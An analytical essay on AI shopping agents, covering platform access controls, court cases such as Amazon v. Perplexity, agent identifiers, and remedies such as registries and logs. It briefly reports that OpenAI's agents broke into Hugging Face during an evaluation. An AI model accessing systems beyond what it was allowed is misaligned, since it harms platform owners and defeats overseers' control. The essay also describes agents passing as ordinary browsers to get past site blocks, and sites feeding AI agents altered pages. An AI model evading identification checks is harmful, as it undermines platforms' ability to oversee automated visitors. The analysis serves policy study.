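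**New bot laws.** Members of Congress have introduced versions of the Grinch bots bill since 2018, but none has passed. AI agents may draw more attention to the bill, but they make it harder to draft, because a broad ban would affect ordinary customers who use agents to shop. The BOTS Act probably already covers an agent that jumps a ticket queue.

In Europe, disclosure rules may instead come from the EU's AI Act, which requires AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. Hogan Lovells describes draft guidelines under which an agent should be instructed to disclose that it is AI wherever it is likely to deal with a person. That would cover an agent that emails a shop about a refund. It is less clear whether it would cover one that only loads pages and clicks buttons, since there may be no person on the other side.

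Italy's fine against Ryanair and the WhatsApp order are precedents for a competition case over agents' access to platforms. However, European regulators may have few complaints to act on for a while, because agents that complete purchases had not reached France when the Autorité wrote its opinion. This lowers the probability of a formal case by 2028. An order that makes a shop admit agents by then is much less likely than a formal case.

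### What other forecasters expect

Analysts and lawyers have published predictions about agents, but mostly without probabilities or dates. Hogan Lovells thinks disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity will become more common. EMARKETER tells retailers to prepare for more shopping agents and notes that Amazon has more to lose than other shops and more money to keep fighting. Both views are consistent with most small shops allowing agents while the largest platform keeps resisting them.

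Forrester put more weight on a partnership between Amazon and OpenAI. In one of the outcomes it described in March 2026, Amazon's product feeds and its Buy for Me feature bring agent purchases to a mass market. Amazon would then be both the main operator of shopping agents and the main company blocking them. This outcome is compatible with the 65 percent forecast, but it would hurt independent developers.

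ICLE's white paper describes competition law as slow but adaptable, and rules written for one sector as rigid. The Autorité de la concurrence, which is usually keener on intervention, has reached a similar conclusion for now. It recommends enforcing existing law and trying non-binding guidance first. If European regulators take that advice, they will bring individual competition cases before they write a law about shopping agents.

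The forecasters could all be underestimating how fast things will change. The Autorité says it is too early for definitive scenarios, and its estimate for 2030 depends on how many people will trust an agent with their money.

### The case for open access

All eight forecasts assume that platforms can decide which agents to admit. Platforms would lose that power if customers were free to use any agent, as they are now free to use any browser.

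Web browsers, which anyone can make without a license from Amazon, already do part of a shopping agent's work. According to Rijo, Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Safari fills in addresses and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than a browser that passively displays a page. The judges did not decide which comparison was better, but they held that the customer is the one visiting the store. If other courts agree, a platform that objects to an agent in the customer's browser will have to raise its objection with the customer.

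Platforms may find it very hard to enforce a ban on agents. An agent in the customer's own browser is difficult to detect, and a store that relies on detection will sometimes suspend people who used no agent at all. Amazon's first technical block on Comet lasted less than a day. If tens of millions of people shopped this way, mass suspensions would cost a store a large part of its sales. The ban would stay in the terms of use, but most people would ignore it, much as brokers ignored Ticketmaster's purchase limits for years.

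Competition between shops would also push large stores to let agents in. A shop without an advertising business gains from nearly every order an agent brings, so many such shops will allow agents. Customers would then notice that their agent works everywhere except at a few large stores. In the calculation above, so many customers would eventually leave those stores that even an ad-funded one would do better to allow agents.

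This is a plausible future for agents that run on the customer's device, and it could happen without any new law. It is less plausible by the end of 2028. Agents probably won't bring enough traffic by then to make Amazon give way, and several of the best-known ones run in the cloud, where platforms can detect them more easily and have stronger legal claims. Platforms may also get better at detecting agents once they build tools specifically for that.

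An enforceable legal right for shoppers to use the agent of their choice in any online shop is further off. Neither the Ninth Circuit's ruling nor the WhatsApp order creates one, and there is perhaps a 5 percent chance that the United States or the EU will adopt one by the end of 2028. Legislators would have to decide what shops could still refuse, because a rule that admitted every agent would also admit agents used by resellers.

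## What do platform access controls mean for the oversight of AI agents?

If platforms keep deciding which AI agents to admit, they will also end up overseeing the ones they let in. Oversight here means being able to see what an agent does, stop it, and hold someone responsible for it. Access controls are good at stopping an agent on one site, but they do little to settle who is responsible for what it does. They are also worse at showing what agents do than at stopping them, because a platform that blocks every agent that identifies itself gives developers a reason to hide theirs.

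### What a platform can see and stop

A platform that allows agents can record which agent placed each order. It can also compare thousands of sessions, so it may notice a fault before any single customer does. But it doesn't see what the customer asked for, so if an agent buys 12 kettles, the platform can't tell whether the customer wanted 12 or the agent misread "1-2".

Platforms can block an agent faster than they can get a court ruling. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on a Sunday evening, Constantin reports, while its lawsuit against Perplexity took nine months to produce an appeals ruling. Blocking is also a useful backup when an agent's own controls are poor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with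 no documented way to stop them.

However, a block covers only one site. Suppose a faulty agent orders the same kettle from five shops. Each shop sees one ordinary sale. Even if one shop notices something odd and blocks the agent, the agent can still order from the other four.

Better access controls at Amazon or United would reveal nothing about the many agents that never visit online shops. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 13 automate work inside companies, such as updating customer records.

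### Identifiers that work across sites

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy for the five-shops problem. Each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, would have an ID. The ID would link to information such as the system's safety documentation and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history.

In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. Each service reports the agent's ID to the company running the agent. After several reports about the same ID, the company investigates and shuts the agent down. Without a shared ID, each service could block the agent's address or revoke its access, but nobody would connect the incidents.

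In another scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates more agents at several AI companies to make them. If each new agent's ID links back to the original agent, investigators can trace the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably do this by tracking internet addresses, but more slowly. A scammer could also use agents without IDs, unless phone services refused to connect them.

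Chan also worked on two related papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that identifiers could produce statistics on how often agents work in high-risk settings. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

An ID that every site can read could also expose the customer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organization's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A shop could see a global identifier that leads to the developer, who could match it to a local identifier for the session. The shop could then report a fault without learning more about the customer than the sale requires.

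### When does it pay to identify an agent?

These proposals depend on developers choosing to identify their agents, or having to. A developer that cares only about money will identify its agent if:

value of access when identified > value of access when hidden − chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a developer earns $1 for each errand its agent completes at a store. Out of 100 errands, a hidden agent completes 90. The store traces two of them to the developer, and each costs the developer $5 in closed accounts and legal fees. Hiding is therefore worth $90 − $10 = $80. The table shows the same calculation under different store policies. All the numbers are illustrative.

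| Identified errands completed, out of 100 | Hidden errands traced | Penalty for each | Value if identified | Value if hidden | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | $5 | $95 | $80 | Identify |
| 50 | 2 | $5 | $50 | $80 | Hide |
| 0 | 2 | $5 | $0 | $80 | Hide |
| 0 | 2 | $50 | $0 | −$10 | Stay away |
| 50 | 10 | $5 | $50 | $40 | Identify |

A store that blocks every identified agent can't get developers to identify themselves, whatever penalty it threatens. A small penalty leaves hiding profitable, and a large one makes the developer give up on the store. That may suit a store that wants no agents, but the developers who give up will be those with the most to lose, and those who keep coming will be the hardest to catch or unable to pay. If a developer could pay only a tenth of the $50 penalty, hiding would again be worth $80. The brokers who settled BOTS Act cases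 paid between 3 and 15 percent of their penalties.

Amazon's current policy is close to the third row. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves but has blocked the best-known ones. Perplexity's refusal to label Comet's agent therefore made business sense, whether or not it was right.

The inequality leaves out reputation, which probably matters most to large companies that want to sign deals with platforms later. It also leaves out how the store treats an agent it recognizes. The store could admit the agent but show it different products or prices.

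### How many agents identify themselves?

At the end of 2025, few developers told websites how to recognize their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied had published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six explicitly used browser-like strings and home or local internet connections, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests cryptographically. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

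These figures are based on companies' documentation, since the researchers didn't test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some of the 21 may disclose more than they document. The figures are also almost a year old, and signing has had prominent backers since then.

More recent evidence shows that agents can be at a disadvantage when they identify themselves. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from about 4,700 popular websites under 16 identities for *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). They changed the name the software gave and kept the rest of the request the same wherever possible.

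| Name given | Sites that refused it but served Chrome |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude's page fetcher | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT's page fetcher | 21.2% |
| Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

A bot with an invented name got into sites much more often than one that gave a well-known AI name. When a site refused Chen and colleagues' software under an AI name, switching to Chrome's name got it in 61 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the internet connection. A developer without a verified identity can therefore often get access by hiding that its software is a bot.

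Many of these sites seem to have been blocking impostors rather than all agents. Chen and colleagues also used Anthropic's real fetcher, which runs from IP addresses that Anthropic has published, to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been denied. It retrieved 77 percent of them. Identifying an agent to sites is therefore easy for Anthropic but much harder for a startup, a researcher or someone running an open-source agent at home.

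The study tested only whether software could read public pages, not whether it could log in or buy anything, and shops may be stricter at checkout. Amazon keeps OpenAI's agents out even though OpenAI was the first of these developers to sign its agent's requests.

About 5 percent of sites gave software calling itself ChatGPT's fetcher altered content, typically a shorter or different version of the page. Many sites did much the same to the unknown bot, so most were probably not singling out AI agents. When Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions from the shortened pages, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than ordinary changes between two browser visits would explain. One major news publisher sent AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text that ordinary visitors didn't get, and a customer who relied on the agent's summary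 would have had no way of knowing.

### Who answers for an act nobody instructed?

The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as a tool and the customer as the person accessing Amazon. This view makes sense when a customer asks for a kettle and the agent buys one. It is harder to apply when an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

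Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that an AI agent can form contracts for its user but can't be liable, because it is software and not a legal entity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* notes that the hard part is determining which person accessed the platform. EFF quotes the Ninth Circuit judges as seeing "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

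When an AI agent accesses a platform without being instructed to, hacking law may not make anyone liable, because the CFAA requires intentional access and nobody may have intended it. Negligence law is a better fit, because liability depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. McCarthy points out that the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its assistant's actions.

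When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the answer depends on whom the customer asks for a refund. Suppose an agent buys a kettle for a customer and also signs them up for a $15-a-month supply of water filters.

- **The bank** can probably refuse. Under the US law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment counts as authorized if the customer gave the agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) mentions exceptions, such as when the customer had already told the bank that the agent's permission was over.
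- **The seller** may have to cancel the subscription. A model law on electronic transactions, which most US states have adopted, lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, according to Stanford Law School. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that companies can't avoid this rule by writing into their terms that the customer is liable for all errors.

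That second rule gives developers and shops a good reason to show the customer the order before the agent pays, but it doesn't settle which of them bears the loss if they don't. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that everyone involved in such a sale will try to pass the loss to someone else.

The developer should usually be responsible for what an agent does without instructions. It trains or chooses the model, decides when the agent must ask for confirmation, and can see the same mistake across many customers, while each customer sees it only once and often too late. There are reasonable exceptions. A customer who turns off a confirmation step has accepted some of the risk, and a marketplace that leaves hidden instructions in its listings has helped to cause the problem. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may be the only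 person anyone can hold responsible.

Perplexity's win may instead shift responsibility toward users. HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence, cites Techdirt editor Mike Masnick, who expects that platforms could send users legal demands, much as the recording industry once sued its own customers.

### Who has the records?

A court deciding whether anyone instructed an act needs to know what the customer typed and what the agent did next. HaystackID points out that records of this may be split among the customer's device, the customer's account and the AI company's servers. If a platform sues only the customer, the AI company isn't a party to the case and can keep deleting records on its usual schedule unless a court order or subpoena stops it. US privacy law may also prevent the company from handing over the content of messages without the customer's consent.

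Platforms' legal victories can make this worse. The March 2026 injunction ordered Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data that its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day. The order never took effect. It had a privacy rationale, but some of the data would also have shown what the agents had done.

Oversight also depends on where the agent runs. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. Following that advice would move more agents onto customers' devices, where their records are more scattered. Comet still depends on Perplexity's servers for instructions, so Perplexity could stop every copy at once, but nobody could do that with an agent that ran entirely on its user's machine.

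### Should platforms be the overseers?

Platforms have several advantages over a regulator. They already have the transaction records, they employ people to look for fraud, and they can act within hours. They also have a reason to care about some of the harm, because a customer whose agent orders too many of an item will probably return the extras.

Platforms often compete with the agents they would oversee. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day. Amazon can have that motive and still be right about security, which makes its decisions hard for outsiders to assess. A platform may also ignore misconduct that makes it money, as the FTC accuses Ticketmaster of doing with brokers.

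Access controls could also hinder researchers. In their court brief, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute cite a 2016 ProPublica investigation showing that advertisers on Facebook could exclude specific ethnic groups. The US housing department sued Facebook after nearly three years of scrutiny that began with that story. If every automated visitor had to identify itself, a platform could block researchers or show them a cleaner version of the site. Chen and colleagues could detect altered pages only because some of their requests looked like an ordinary browser's.

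Rules that improve oversight of agents can therefore hinder oversight of platforms. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbor for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. An identification law would need a similar exception, though someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

Platforms would also learn more about people. Chan and colleagues warn that sites could track an agent's ID across interactions, as they now track people with cookies, and that an agent active for months would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Businesses could then try to influence the agent's choices. Companies might also add information about users to the IDs and use it to rank them, which could unfairly shut some people out of services.

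Platforms are better suited to responding first than to making the final decision. They should be able to immediately stop an agent that is causing trouble, but someone else should be able to review a permanent ban.

### Four remedies

**A neutral registry** would let any developer prove who runs an agent without needing its own block of internet addresses or a platform's approval. Chan and colleagues suggest modeling it on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such a registry would help small developers most and reduce the power of companies that screen traffic for others. Two of these companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, handled traffic for 49 percent of the sites in Chen and colleagues' study but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals of AI names.

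A registry can't show that an agent is being used in good faith. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) compares signed identities for agents with the standards that let email providers verify senders, which reduced some kinds of abuse but did not end spam or phishing. Someone with a valid key can lie about what an agent is for, so sites would still have to watch how it behaves.

**A duty to admit identified agents** would give agents a reason to identify themselves, but a duty to admit all of them would go too far because it would cover resellers' agents and faulty ones. A narrower rule could bar platforms from treating an agent worse just because it identified itself. The platform could still limit purchases, ask the customer to confirm an order or block an agent that misbehaved. In the second row of the earlier table, such a rule would raise the identified agent's completed errands from 50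 to about 90, and identifying would be worth more than hiding even with the penalty at $5.

Regulators could test this rule on public pages with few resources by requesting each page twice under different names. Chen and colleagues checked nearly 20,000 pages this way in about two hours on one machine. Checkout pages would be harder to test because they require accounts and real purchases.

Platforms that sell advertising would bear most of the cost of such a rule. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) predicts that online shops, government portals and booking sites will gain from agents that follow published limits, but notes that even well-behaved automation can reduce revenue at ad-funded sites. Amazon sells advertising as well as goods, so it would probably fight the rule.

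Platforms could slow unidentified agents down instead of banning them. Chan and colleagues recommend this for financial services, so that people without IDs for their agents still get access. Like other rate limits, it would hinder resellers far more than someone buying one item.

**Logs open to regulators** would help most in establishing who was responsible. The developer would log the customer's instructions and the agent's actions, the platform would log the orders, and a shared identifier would link the two sets of records. A regulator investigating the unwanted water filters could then check whether the customer had asked for them.

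Such logs would also record people's private lives in detail. A sensible rule would set a fixed period for keeping the logs and require a court order or a specific complaint before a regulator could see them. Requiring logs for every small purchase would be excessive. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where agents make large financial transactions or contact people, and the same is probably true of logs.

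**Public enforcement** works only if the regulator can find violations. In the second row of the table, a regulator that relied on the $5 penalty alone would have to trace more than 8 of every 100 hidden errands, up from 2, before it was worthwhile for an agent to identify itself. If the regulator could still trace only 2, the penalty would have to rise above $20. The BOTS Act allowed large penalties from the start, but the FTC rarely used them. To enforce a new law on agents, a regulator would need money for testing, access to platforms' records and staff who can use those records.

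The registry should come first, because a rule protecting identified agents is of little use to developers who can't prove who they are. The rule on equal treatment should come next, before any large penalties for hiding an agent's identity. Starting with penalties would mostly drive away developers who were willing to identify their agents but would be refused access once they did.
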